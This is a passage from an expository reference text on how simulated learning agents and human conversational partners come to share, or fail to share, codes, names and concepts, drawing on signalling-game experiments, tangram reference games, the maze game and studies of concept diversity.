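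Kondylidis and colleagues also tested two groups of two agents, in which agents at first interacted only with members of the other group. All runs reached the maximum reward, about half of them through successful misunderstandings. Average alignment was 0.86 within a group and 0.64 overall, so agents were more aligned with the groupmate they had never met than with their partners. Once all the agents could interact with each other, the average reward ended at 0.68.

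The same pattern appeared with two harder reward rules. One had three states and three acts, which makes a lucky guess less likely. The other gave a reward of 3 or −3 in the first state but only 1 or −1 in the second. A receiver that ignores the signal and always does the first state's act averages (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, half of what a perfect code earns, so it has less reason to use the signal.

These are very small games, and the agents are tables of numbers. The agents may also be unusually slow to adapt, because their tables count old rewards as much as new ones and they have stopped exploring by the time they meet a new partner. In the last 5,000 episodes of the first phase alone, each agent in a settled pair adds about 1,250 to its value for the signal it uses in each state. A few failures with Cara barely change that total. Agents with shorter memories might adapt to her.

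### Why a third agent can make the difference

Kondylidis and colleagues concluded that agents in this setting are guaranteed to develop a shared code only if there are at least three of them and every agent can interact with every other. The derivation below is original to this reference and gives a less demanding condition.

Let R(s) be the right act in state s, cᵢ(s) the signal agent i sends in that state, and aⱼ(m) the act agent j takes when it hears signal m. Assume that each state has a different right act and that there are exactly as many signals as states.

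1. If i and j interact and always succeed, then aⱼ(cᵢ(s)) = R(s) for every state s.
2. With no signals to spare, this is possible only if i sends a different signal in each state and j does a different act on each signal. We can therefore work backwards from the act to the signal: cᵢ(s) = aⱼ⁻¹(R(s)).
3. The right-hand side does not depend on i, so all of j's partners must send the same code.

If we draw a line between every two agents who interact, step 3 implies that agents connected by a path of two lines send the same code. The same is then true of agents connected by a path with any even number of lines. In a triangle of Ana, Ben and Cara, Ana and Cara send the same code because both interact with Ben, and Ana and Ben do because both interact with Cara. All three therefore send the same code, and they must also read signals in the same way.

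The same holds for any connected network that contains a loop with an odd number of agents. If the route between two agents has an odd number of lines, a detour around the loop makes it even. Without an odd loop, the network splits into two groups with lines only between them. Agents in the same group share a sending code, but the two groups' codes can be opposed. The networks in which successful misunderstandings appeared are all of this kind. They have two agents, three agents with one pair that doesn't interact, or four agents who interact only across groups.

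By this argument, not every pair has to interact. Five agents in a ring form only five of the ten possible pairs, but they must still share a code if all five pairs succeed. Kondylidis and colleagues relax their condition in a similar way for larger populations. They propose a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents who all interact with each other, which makes the team the smallest odd loop. They argue that anyone who succeeds with one of the three shares the team's code.

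Their experiments do not distinguish the two conditions, because every network they tested either connected all pairs of agents or had no loop with an odd number of agents. A network of four agents with all but one pair connected would be a good test, because it contains triangles even though not every pair interacts.

### Evidence from neural networks

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, found something very similar before Kondylidis and colleagues, who describe their question as new. Each agent was a neural network that saw half of an image. Two agents exchanged messages and then tried to choose the right caption for the whole image from ten. When only two agents trained together, they did well with each other, but an agent playing with itself scored 10%, which is chance. With three or more agents who all interacted, each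 did as well with itself as with its partners.

In Hanabi, self-play agents succeed with their own copies but fail with strangers. The pairs that Graesser and colleagues trained succeeded with each other but failed with their own copies. Opposed codes fail in any loop with an odd number of agents, and an agent playing with itself is a loop of one, so self-play is a quick way to check for opposed codes without a third agent.

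*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) also found that agents in perfectly symmetric roles each developed their own code instead of a shared one, even though they used their messages to solve the task.

The network argument assumes perfect success, which real learners often don't achieve. Graesser and colleagues arranged five communities of five agents in a chain. Every community contained triangles, so perfect success with no spare signals would have required all the agents to share one code. Neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as members of the same community did, but the two at the ends could not communicate at all, so small differences between neighbours can evidently add up along a chain.

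In Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, ten agents tried to match each other's actions. In fully connected and random networks, they developed almost perfectly shared codes. In a ring, and in a ring with a few extra connections, they developed local dialects, and an agent might use one vocabulary to speak and another to listen. A ring of ten has no odd loop, so the argument allows two codes there, but it doesn't explain why so many dialects survived. The game also penalised agents for repeating any one action too often, and Dubova and colleagues suggest that the agents in the ring learned to avoid this penalty but failed to coordinate through their messages. These agents still scored higher than those in any other network. Dubova and colleagues attribute the shared codes to long-range connections. All their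 networks had ten agents, so they did not compare odd rings with even ones.

### Agents that choose their partners

Agents like Ana and Ben can learn to avoid their own type without an experimenter separating them. In Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, 100 agents learned both how to signal and whom to visit. By the end, 87% of the simulations contained what Fulker and colleagues call a hybrid group, in which half the types behave like Ana, half behave like Ben, and each visits almost only the opposite type. With three states instead of two, 71% of all agents belonged to hybrid groups.

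Counting the codes explains the increase. With N states, N signals and N acts, there are N! perfect codes that everyone could share, but N!(N! − 1) ÷ 2 ways to pair two different codes, one code for each direction.

| States | Shared codes | Hybrid pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 276 |

If a pair's two directions settle independently and every code is equally likely, the chance that they share a code is 1/N!, where N is the number of states. That is one in two with two states and one in 24 with four. With more than two states, the codes can also partly agree. In nine of the 15 hybrid pairings for three states, the partners use the same signal for one of the states.

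An outsider who listens to a balanced hybrid group with two states learns nothing from the signals, because a ping is as likely to mean red as green. A newcomer may not expose the mismatch either. Cara had to deal with both Ana and Ben, but the newcomers in Fulker and colleagues' simulations could choose whom to visit. If they learned quickly whom to choose, they joined hybrid groups roughly in proportion to those groups' share of the population. With that choice, Cara could join Ana and Ben by adopting Ben's habits and visiting only Ana.

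Fulker and colleagues therefore suggest a more targeted test: connect two agents who share a partner but don't normally interact. If the two agents fail to coordinate, they may belong to a hybrid group. Ana and Cara failed this test when Kondylidis and colleagues lifted the restriction on their interactions.

### Spare signals

Even a triangle does not guarantee a shared code if agents have more signals than they need. Suppose Ana uses a ping and a buzz, Ben a click and a whistle, and Cara a hum and a rattle. Each can learn what the other two's signals mean and keep sending their own. All three then communicate successfully, although no two of them share a code.

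*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) showed that this kind of coordination can generalise badly to new partners. Its agents, each made up of a sender and a receiver, described photographs with messages of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allowed far more messages than there were photographs. In a ring of twenty agents, each trained only with its neighbours. They picked out the right photograph 97% of the time with partners from training, but only 5% with new partners.

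Michel and colleagues then changed one part of the training, so that each receiver learned only from its own agent's sender. The senders still learned from how well neighbouring receivers understood them. A receiver could no longer learn a separate language for each neighbour, so the senders had to move towards signals that their neighbours already understood. Accuracy rose to 99.8% with training partners and 96% with new ones. On a simpler set of artificial objects, accuracy with new partners rose only from 8% to 40%, so training each receiver on its own agent's sender does not always produce a common language.

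### Does anyone misunderstand anything?

One could object that Ana and Ben understand each other perfectly well, since Ben does exactly what red calls for when Ana sends a ping on red. They have one code for each direction, as a Dane and a Swede might each speak their own language and follow the other's. On this view, it doesn't matter what Ana would have done on a ping, because nobody ever sends her a ping on red.

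Much of the objection is right for the agents in these experiments. They have no intentions beyond the values in their tables, and within the pair their signals carry full information about the light. Their failure with Cara shows that they used a different code in each direction and could not tell her which one applied. It does not prove that they misunderstood each other earlier. If receivers could take account of who was speaking, Cara could learn Ana's and Ben's pings separately, as people do with speakers of two languages.

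The objection is weaker if the agents believe that they share a single code. The Dane knows that the Swede is speaking Swedish, but if Ana assumes that Ben reads a ping as she does, she has a false belief about what he does with the switch. She will then infer the wrong reward rule however often they succeed, so it is fair to call this a misunderstanding. Failing to coordinate with new partners gives Ana her first evidence against the assumption.

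The learners in Kondylidis and colleagues' experiments never make this inference, and no people took part. People might be more likely to assume a shared code, but they could also ask Ben what he did with the switch.

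## How do people settle on names for things that have none?

Unlike the agents that developed opposite codes, people can ask each other what a signal means. Psychologists use the repeated reference game to study what difference this makes. One player, the director, describes an item so that another, the matcher, can pick it out from several. They repeat this with the same items, usually in a new order, and the experimenter compares the director's descriptions across rounds. In 1964, Krauss and Weinheimer found that directors' descriptions of the same figure grew shorter with repetition.

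The game is most revealing when the items have no ready names. Many experimenters use tangrams, which are abstract figures made by rearranging seven simple shapes. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* (2023) explains that partners usually start with no common ground about how to refer to these figures.

### Twelve figures, six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, gave eight pairs of students the same 12 tangrams on cards. A screen stood between the partners. The director's cards lay in a target order, and the matcher had to put hers in that order while the two talked freely. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes and misplaced only 2% of the cards. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

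One director first described a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone, inviting the matcher to object. The director dropped the questioning tone in the third round and the mention of arms in the fourth, and from then on called the figure "the ice skater". Other pairs saw the same figure as a ballerina, or as a person leaning left with a tail. Any of these names would have worked, so the choice was partly arbitrary, as in Lewis's account of convention.

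Matchers helped create the names. In the first round, they asked for more detail on 36% of the placements, and on 37% they offered a detail for the director to confirm. Sometimes they replaced the director's description. One director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying something, or to look like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left, and the director agreed and called it that in the next round.

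Descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from one position to the next in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the shortening, that directors say only as much as they need to rule out the other cards. That would explain why descriptions get shorter towards the end of each round, when few cards are left, but the effect should be as large in the sixth round as in the first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that by the sixth round the pair had agreed on names that hardly depended on which cards remained. The comparison isn't decisive, because a description of eight words has little room to shrink.

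Directors might also become briefer simply through practice. Several experiments count against this:

- Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers shortened their descriptions in 1964 only if the listener could speak in return, according to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. In 1966, people speaking into a tape recorder shortened theirs less.
- Hupet and Chantraine (1992) asked people to describe the same items repeatedly for an imagined partner who would see the descriptions later. The descriptions did not get shorter, and some grew longer.

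*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) points out that speakers also shorten their descriptions for a silent listener if they receive some sign that the listener is choosing correctly. If the signs show repeated errors, they keep the descriptions long. Speakers seem to need evidence that they have been understood before they shorten a description, and conversation provides plenty of it.

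### Conceptual pacts

Once two people have agreed on a name, they tend to keep it even when a shorter one would do. Brennan and Clark showed this in 1996 with familiar objects. Speakers called a picture of a shoe "the shoe" when it appeared among unrelated objects, but switched to something like "the pennyloafer" when it appeared among other shoes. When the unrelated objects returned, many speakers kept saying "pennyloafer", although "shoe" would again have been enough.

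Theories in which a speaker chooses words by looking only at the items on display have trouble explaining this. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, discuss one such theory, by David Olson. They note that the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more, leads to much the same prediction. "Pennyloafer" is more informative than the last phase requires.

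Brennan and Clark proposed that the partners had made a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. They also found that speakers used more hedges, such as "sort of", in early rounds than in later ones. A speaker who hedges presents a description as a proposal that the partner can still reject.

If a pact is an agreement between two people, it should matter who breaks it. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested this with an actor who repeatedly referred to objects by agreed names, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the actor or a newcomer asked for the same object, using either the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". Listeners found the object equally fast whichever speaker used the old name, but they were slower to look at it when the original partner used a new name than when the newcomer did. Apparently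 they expected the original partner to keep using the old name unless a different object was meant, and didn't expect this of the newcomer.

Listeners carry the link between a name and an object over to other speakers, but they expect only the partner who agreed to the name to keep using it. Barr and Keysar reported in 2002 that listeners were no slower when a new speaker used names the listeners had established with somebody else, and they took this as evidence against partner-specific pacts. Metzing and Brennan's listeners were also no slower when a new speaker used the old names.

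### Hearing the words without taking part

In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had a director play six rounds of the tangram game with one matcher, then six more with another, using the same figures. The second matcher had spent the first six rounds in one of four places, and the director knew which. Each of these four conditions had eight groups of three students.

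| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Director's words per figure, last round with the old partner | Director's words per figure, first round with the new partner | Definite names in that first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Watched the figures and listened by video from the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Sat behind the director, heard everything, could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
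| Did an unrelated task in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

A definite name, such as "the stair climber", presupposes that the listener knows which figure it refers to, while an opening description such as "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs" does not.

The third row bears most directly on the difference between sharing words and sharing referents. These listeners had repeatedly heard every name the first pair settled on, but had not seen the figures the names referred to. Directors treated them much like people who had heard nothing, and used even more words with them. A person who hears "the stair climber" without seeing the figure has learned the phrase but cannot yet use it to pick out a figure.

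Those who watched by video had all the information that the silent companions had, yet directors were less willing to rely on it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest this was because the director could see the companion paying attention, so both could assume the companion was part of the conversation. As with Betty's separate messages to Fred and Barney, people can have the same information without having common ground. The comparison is imperfect because the video group came from a different university, although all four groups did about equally well with the first matcher.

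The last row also helps separate the effect of practice from the effect of agreement between partners. With an entirely new partner, directors needed 30 words per figure in the first round, compared with 41 in the first round with their original partner. In the remaining rounds, their descriptions were at most about three words shorter than with the original partner. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark also looked for directors who announced a name for future use, as in "let's call this one stair climber from now on", and found none.

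These results mostly concern what directors assumed about their listeners. In 1989 Schober and Clark tested the listeners' own understanding. While a director and matcher played the tangram game, an overhearer tried to arrange another set of the figures from what the director said. Overhearers did worse than matchers, whether they listened to a recording or sat in the same room as the pair. They did better if they had listened from the beginning than if they joined after the pair had shortened the names.

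Overhearing a conversation therefore helps, but it does not make up for being unable to respond. A pair moves on as soon as the matcher is satisfied, even if an overhearer is still confused. An overhearer who pictures the stair climber differently cannot ask "the one with the diamond on the right?" to check. Overhearers may also have tried less hard, since nobody was relying on them.

### A model of learning what a partner means

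Hawkins and colleagues built a mathematical model that covers both the shrinking descriptions and the fresh start with a new partner. In the model, each person is unsure what words mean to the current partner and learns from each exchange. Let φₖ be partner k's lexicon, the set of links between words and objects that this partner uses, and let D be what has happened between the two so far. By Bayes' rule,

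P(φₖ | D) ∝ P(D | φₖ) × P(φₖ).

The middle term is how likely the exchange would have been if the partner used that lexicon. The last term is what a person expects of the partner before the exchange starts.

Suppose Ana and Ben have two figures in front of them, a skater and a kneeler, and Ana wants to call the skater "dancer".

1. She thinks there is a 0.55 chance that "dancer" means the skater to Ben, and a 0.45 chance that it means the kneeler.
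2. She says "dancer", and Ben picks the skater. Assume for the example that he picks the figure he associates with a word 90% of the time. His choice then had a probability of 0.9 if "dancer" means the skater to him, and 0.1 if it means the kneeler.
3. Her new probability that it means the skater is (0.55 × 0.9) ÷ (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.495 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.92.

A second success raises it to 0.99. If Ben had picked the kneeler the first time, it would have dropped to 0.12.

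When Ana and Ben misunderstand each other, they learn different things. Ana learns that Ben takes "dancer" to mean the kneeler. Ben, once told the right answer, learns that Ana uses it for the skater. If each then adapts to the other, they will misunderstand each other again, like two people who step the same way to let each other pass. In the simulations, pairs that started with a failure still settled on a code, and which code they settled on depended on later exchanges. Hawkins and colleagues gave older exchanges less weight, so an early mistake did not interfere for long.

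The shortening follows from how speakers in the model choose their words. They weigh the chance of being understood against the effort of speaking. In some of the simulations, a description's value was

0.76 × (expected log of the probability that the listener picks the right figure) − 0.24 × (number of words).

The logarithm makes misleading a listener much worse than leaving him guessing. Suppose Ana can say "dancer", "skater" or both, and is 55% sure that each word will point Ben to the right figure. If she uses one word, there is a 45% chance that it points him to the wrong one. If she uses both, the chance that both point to the wrong one is 0.45², or about 20%. If the words point to different figures, Ben ignores them and guesses. Assume that he picks the right figure 99% of the time when the words point to it, 1% when they point to the other one and 50% when he guesses.

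| Ana's confidence in each word | Expected log, one word | Expected log, two words | Gain × 0.76 | Cost of the second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −2.08 | −1.28 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 92% | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

At first the second word is worth saying. Once Ana is 92% sure of each word, one is enough, and she can drop either. In this account, people start with a long description in case one word fails, and the part they keep becomes the name. Real conversations fit this fairly well. In one example that Hawkins and colleagues quote, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" ended up as "martini". John Carroll found that in about three-quarters of Krauss and Weinheimer's 1964 transcripts, the final name had been prominent in the opening description, often as its main noun.

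The model is much simpler than what it explains. Its speakers have two objects and at most two words, and their average description shrinks from about 1.5 words to one. The matchers in the tangram game asked questions and suggested names, but the model's listeners only choose an object, after which both players see whether the choice was right.

### From one partner to a community

People go back to long descriptions when they meet a new partner, yet names still spread, so people must carry over some of what they learned from earlier partners without treating all partners alike. Hawkins and colleagues treat each partner's lexicon as drawn from a shared distribution, Θ, which represents how people in the community tend to use words. What Ana learns about Ben slightly changes her beliefs about Θ, and those beliefs set her expectations of the next person.

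To simplify, suppose Ana has no initial leaning and knows for certain how each past partner used "dancer". If her prior beliefs carry the weight that Hawkins and colleagues gave them, the probability that the next stranger will use it for the skater is (n + 1) ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of past partners and n is how many of them used it that way. If all of them did, the probability is 2/3 after one partner, 3/4 after two, and 4/5 after three. Ana can therefore be nearly certain about Ben after two exchanges and still have good reason to give a stranger a longer description.

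Hawkins and colleagues tested this on 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played a tangram game by text chat with the other three members in turn, knowing each time that the partner was new. Descriptions got shorter as a pair kept playing and longer again when the partner changed. But the first description for each new partner also got shorter as people went through the group. Of the three versions of the model they compared, only the one with both levels produced all of these patterns.

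Within groups, pairs who were not currently playing together also increasingly used some of the same words for a figure. The measure was lenient, since a single shared content word counted as a match. The groups were also small and closed, so by the end everyone had played with everyone else. Fay and colleagues (2010) had earlier found a similar gradual spread in groups of eight who communicated by drawing, but studied only four groups.

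Names can spread even if people never know whom they are dealing with. In a 2015 experiment by Centola and Baronchelli, pairs of players saw a picture of an unfamiliar face and tried to give it the same name. In each round, players met a random neighbour from their network, without learning who it was or how many neighbours they had. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone converged on a single name, although nobody had proposed one to the group. Where players met only a few fixed neighbours, different names could persist in different parts of the network, much like the dialects that Dubova and colleagues found among simulated agents in a ring.

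The players were anonymous, so they had to treat all their experience as evidence about a single population. Hawkins and colleagues argue that this is why theories that ignore partners' identities do well on experiments like this one, and that such theories fit ordinary conversation less well.

The face was on the screen the whole time, so the players only had to agree on a name. In the tangram game, the matcher also had to work out which figure the director meant, but both players knew that they had the same 12 figures, and the experimenter told them about any mistakes after each round. A pair didn't need a shared concept, because the possible referents were fixed and the matcher only had to find the right card. One of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun". If the two sets of cards had differed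 without the players knowing, "the ice skater" could have become a settled name for two different figures. Pairs in the maze game, by contrast, must agree on how to divide up a layout before they can name its parts.

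## Do people who use the same words have the same thing in mind?

Two players in the maze game can mean different things by a word as simple as "row", even though they see the same layout. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow students play it from separate rooms. Each player's screen showed small boxes joined by paths, on a grid of up to six by six, along with only that player's own position and goal.

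Gates blocked some of the paths. To change her gates, a player had to guide her partner onto a switch that appeared only on her screen. When he stepped on it, all her blocked paths opened and all her open ones closed. The players therefore had to keep telling each other where they were.

Garrod and Anderson recorded 29 pairs of players in 56 games and collected 1,396 descriptions of positions. They sorted nearly all of them into four types and argued that each type depends on a different mental model of the maze. The table shows how players could describe the same box using each type.

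| Type | Share of descriptions | Example | How the speaker pictures the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 36.8% | From the bottom right, go two along and two up | Boxes linked by routes, as on an underground map |
| Co-ordinate | 23.4% | C 4 | Rows and columns that cross |
| Line | 22.5% | Third column from the right, two from the bottom | Parallel lines with boxes along them |
| Figural | 17.3% | The top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | A collection of shapes |

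A speaker's model makes some boxes easier to describe than others. One pair that described positions by routes had trouble describing a box just above the bottom left corner, because the only route to it was very long. "Two above the corner" would have been enough, but the speaker listed a box, then a gap, then two more boxes. Garrod and Anderson argue that the shorter description made no sense in a model built from routes.

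Another pair invented a part of the maze. One player said that a box sticking out on the right was "like a right indicator", and the two were soon talking about the top, middle and bottom right indicators. This resembles the conceptual pacts that people form when describing tangrams, but here the players also had to decide which boxes to treat as one part.

### One word, two models

Some pairs used "row" only for horizontal lines of boxes, while others used it only for vertical ones. In one game, both uses appeared within a few turns. The first player said he was in the bottom row, meaning a horizontal line. The second player said he was in "row five", meaning the fifth vertical line. The first player did not object and used "row" for vertical lines in his next two descriptions. The second player then shortened the scheme to pairs of numbers, such as "three, three", and both players used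 numbers for their remaining 54 descriptions.

Even players who agree that rows are horizontal can use the word in two ways. For some pairs, "row" meant any horizontal line, so they had to say "the second row from the bottom". Others said just "the second row", as people say "the second floor", because they pictured the rows as already numbered. If somebody turned the maze upside down, this second row would keep its number but would no longer be second from the bottom. Pairs who numbered the rows avoided "the bottom row", and most of them said "the bottom line" instead, apparently to distinguish the two meanings.

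A description can also fit several schemes equally well. Garrod and Anderson point out that the centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" whether the letters run from the left or the right and the numbers from the top or the bottom. Likewise, bay 4 in Ana and Ben's warehouse has the same number from either end.

Suppose Ana knows which box Ben is in, hears him name it as she would, and began by thinking all four schemes equally likely.

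| Ben's box | Number of such boxes | Schemes that give it Ana's name | Chance that Ben uses Ana's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Elsewhere in the middle row or middle column | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Anywhere else | 16 | 1 | 100% |

A matching name settles the question if the box is in a corner, but gives her no evidence if it is in the centre. In the maze game she would not even know which box Ben was in, so she might not discover a mismatch until he reported reaching her switch and her gates did not move.

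### How partners fall into step

Partners usually ended up describing the maze in the same way. Garrod and Anderson compared the first and second games of 20 pairs. Both partners favoured the same type of description in 10 pairs in the first game and in 19 pairs in the second. If players had chosen independently, fewer than a third of pairs would have matched in either game.

Pairs of players rarely arrived at a shared way of describing the maze by discussing it. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation, such as a suggestion to imagine the maze as a grid, in only 15 games. Pairs usually negotiated late, after they had run into trouble, and only 59% of the descriptions that followed fitted the agreed scheme.

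Garrod and Anderson propose that speakers follow a simpler rule, called output/input co-ordination. Each speaker describes things using the same model and meanings they needed to understand their partner's last relevant description. They can do this without working out what their partner believes. If Ben says "third row, two along", Ana has to picture rows to understand him, and she then uses rows to describe her own position. If he cannot make sense of her answer, he can restate it in the way he expected.

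A pair that strictly obeyed this rule could never change its scheme. Garrod and Anderson suggest that pairs avoid this when one player leads and the other follows. The player who introduced vertical rows was such a leader. He questioned his partner's descriptions when they did not fit his current scheme, while his partner questioned none of his. In another pair, the leader used the role to prevent change. When his partner shortened "second box on the right" to "second right", the leader repeated the longer form as a question.

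The rule has a second weakness, which Garrod and Anderson acknowledge. As long as Ana can interpret Ben's descriptions with her own scheme, she assumes he has the same one, but she could be wrong, as the "C 3" example shows.

In 2004, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod developed these ideas into a general theory of conversation, the interactive alignment account. It relies on priming, the tendency to reuse what one has just heard or said. Partners prime each other's words, sentence structures and models of the situation. Alignment at one level encourages alignment at the others, so partners who use the same words should tend to form the same model of what they are talking about. According to the theory, this mostly happens automatically.

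### Does matching words produce matching models?

Mills and Healey (2008), in *Semantic negotiation in dialogue*, argue that priming cannot explain what happens in the maze game. Pairs tend to abandon the descriptions they use early on, which should become entrenched if people reuse whatever they have heard most. Typically, players begin with descriptions like "the piece of the maze sticking out", describe positions by row and column after 30 minutes, and say "6,1" after 45. Garrod and Anderson's players had shifted in the same direction. Between the first game and the second, the share of speakers who favoured figural descriptions fell from 25% to 5%, while the share who favoured co-ordinates rose from 11% to 31%.

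Partners also match each other's words closely while they are misunderstanding each other. In one of Mills and Healey's transcripts, a player says she is in the fourth row, fifth square. Her partner asks where that is, and she replies "the end bit". The partner thanks her and describes her own position as "on the end bit right at the top". They matched words because the row description had failed, and they avoid rows for many turns afterwards. When players in such games return to rows, they may count from the other side or use "row" for vertical lines. A researcher who measured only lexical overlap, the share of words that recur between partners, could mistake this trouble for agreement.

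Mills and Healey conclude that partners develop a common model largely by dealing with problems. When a word fails, a player learns how far they can rely on it, then changes part of the description and keeps the rest. For example, one player told another to go to the top of the fifth "row", and the other replied that she couldn't get to the top of the fifth "line". Because she repeated the rest of the description, the replacement stood out.

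Healey (1995), in *Communication as a Special Case of Misunderstanding*, had already proposed that repair drives this process. He ran three experiments to compare Garrod and Anderson's rule with Clark's view that each pair of partners builds up its own mutual beliefs, and concluded that neither fully explained the results.

*Clarifying spatial descriptions* (Mills and Healey, 2006) tested whether repair has a causal role by inserting fake clarification requests into the game. Twenty-one pairs of students solved 12 mazes while communicating by text chat. Now and then, after a player described a position, the server sent a question that seemed to come from the partner, either a general "what?" or a repetition of one of the player's words. The server intercepted the player's answer, replied with something like "ok", and let the conversation continue. None of the players reported noticing. Another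 12 pairs played without interference.

Pairs who played normally came to rely mainly on co-ordinates. Pairs who received fake questions also moved towards lines and co-ordinates, but more slowly, and had not settled on co-ordinates by the end. The immediate effect of a question was small. When players answered one with another description of a position, 71% of their answers were the same type of description as before. Of the 41 answers that changed type, 27 moved towards shapes or routes and 14 towards lines or co-ordinates.

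Requests for clarification can therefore affect which model a pair uses. But in this experiment they delayed pairs' usual move to abstract schemes, so the result does not show that repair helps. This is not surprising, since the partner had not asked the question and may have understood. The player received a sign of trouble but learned nothing about the partner's model. Mills and Healey suggest that the questions may have made players less confident. A better test of their theory would compare pairs who can repair real misunderstandings with pairs who cannot.

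The two accounts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Garrod and Anderson's rule already has the listener restate a description that does not fit. Priming could explain why partners are consistent from one turn to the next, and repair could help explain why they change. Neither process makes matching words a reliable sign that partners have matching models.

### When partners start with different ideas

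In the maze game, researchers have to infer players' models from what they say. In *The influence of conceptual (mis)match on collaborative referring in dialogue*, Knutsen and Le Bigot asked people what they thought before they talked. Fifty-two people each looked at tangram pictures alone and typed what they saw. They then paired up and played a matching game with 32 of the pictures, describing each one in four rounds and swapping roles after every round.

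Partners had independently seen the same thing, such as a hammer, in only 29% of the usable cases. When they had seen different things:

- both partners used more words in the first round
- the director was less likely to reuse the first round's name in the second round
- directors were more likely to hedge, for example with "kind of", over the game as a whole.

The effect on reuse had disappeared by the third round, and there was no reliable effect on the number of speaking turns. A different starting point made it harder for the pairs to agree on a name, but they largely overcame this within a few rounds.

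Knutsen and Le Bigot could not control which partners saw a picture the same way, so the pictures that partners agreed on may have been easier to describe. When they accounted for how many people in the whole sample saw a picture that way, the effects on words, reuse and hedging remained. But they did not measure how partners saw the pictures after the game began. If Ana sees an axe, Ben sees a hammer and they settle on "hammer", they can place the card correctly whether Ana has come to see a hammer or has just learned which picture Ben calls by that name.

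Which words partners share also matters. In 2012, Riccardo Fusaroli and colleagues reported on pairs who made difficult visual judgements together. Pairs tended to adopt each other's language, but this general matching did not improve their joint performance. They did better when they matched selectively on words that were useful for the task, such as expressions of confidence. This makes sense if each person has to weigh the other's confidence against their own. If Ana and Ben mean about the same thing by "fairly sure", they can tell whose judgement to trust, while sharing other words does not help them choose. The finding is a correlation, however, so pairs who worked well together for other reasons may also have been quicker to find a common scale.

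### Differences that nobody notices

People can have different concepts for the same ordinary noun. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about one of ten animals or ten politicians, and answered every question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people chosen at random agreed with each other only about half the time.

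Marti and colleagues then estimated how many groups of like-minded people there were for each word. Their statistical model is biased toward fewer groups but allows more if the answers differ by more than a person's usual inconsistency would explain.

In a simplified case with two people, the model starts with even odds that they share a concept. Each question has four possible pairs of answers. If the two people have separate concepts, each pair has a probability of 0.25. If they share one, each of the two matching pairs has a probability of about 0.44 and each of the two differing pairs about 0.06. A match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared concept by 0.44 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.76, and a difference multiplies them by 0.06 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.24. With 36 questions, a shared concept is the more likely explanation if the two people's answers match on at least 26.

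Marti and colleagues asked roughly 90 people about each word and found 5 to 13 concepts per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The chance that two random people shared a concept ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar counts. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

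Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would answer as they did. They tended to expect about two-thirds to agree, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Even people whose answer was extremely rare usually thought they were in the majority.

The exact counts depend on how one draws the boundaries between groups. They could be too low, because more questions might have revealed more differences, or too high, if people remembered their first answers and so appeared more consistent than they were. The finding that people overestimate agreement is more reliable, because it comes from comparing their guesses directly with the answers, without any grouping.

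Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would probably still point to the same bird in the garden, so Marti and colleagues' results do not mean that people use "finch" for different birds. The two people's concepts differ because each associates different things with finches, but most conversations never involve those associations.

People can differ over clear cases as well as borderline ones. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had one group of participants adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and had 684 other people rate the emotions in them. People disagreed most about whether a face looked positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy the faces were varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues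 adjusted for differences in how each person used the scale. Still, a disagreement about how happy a smiling face looks is milder than one about whether it is happy at all.

### Conversations that stop making sense

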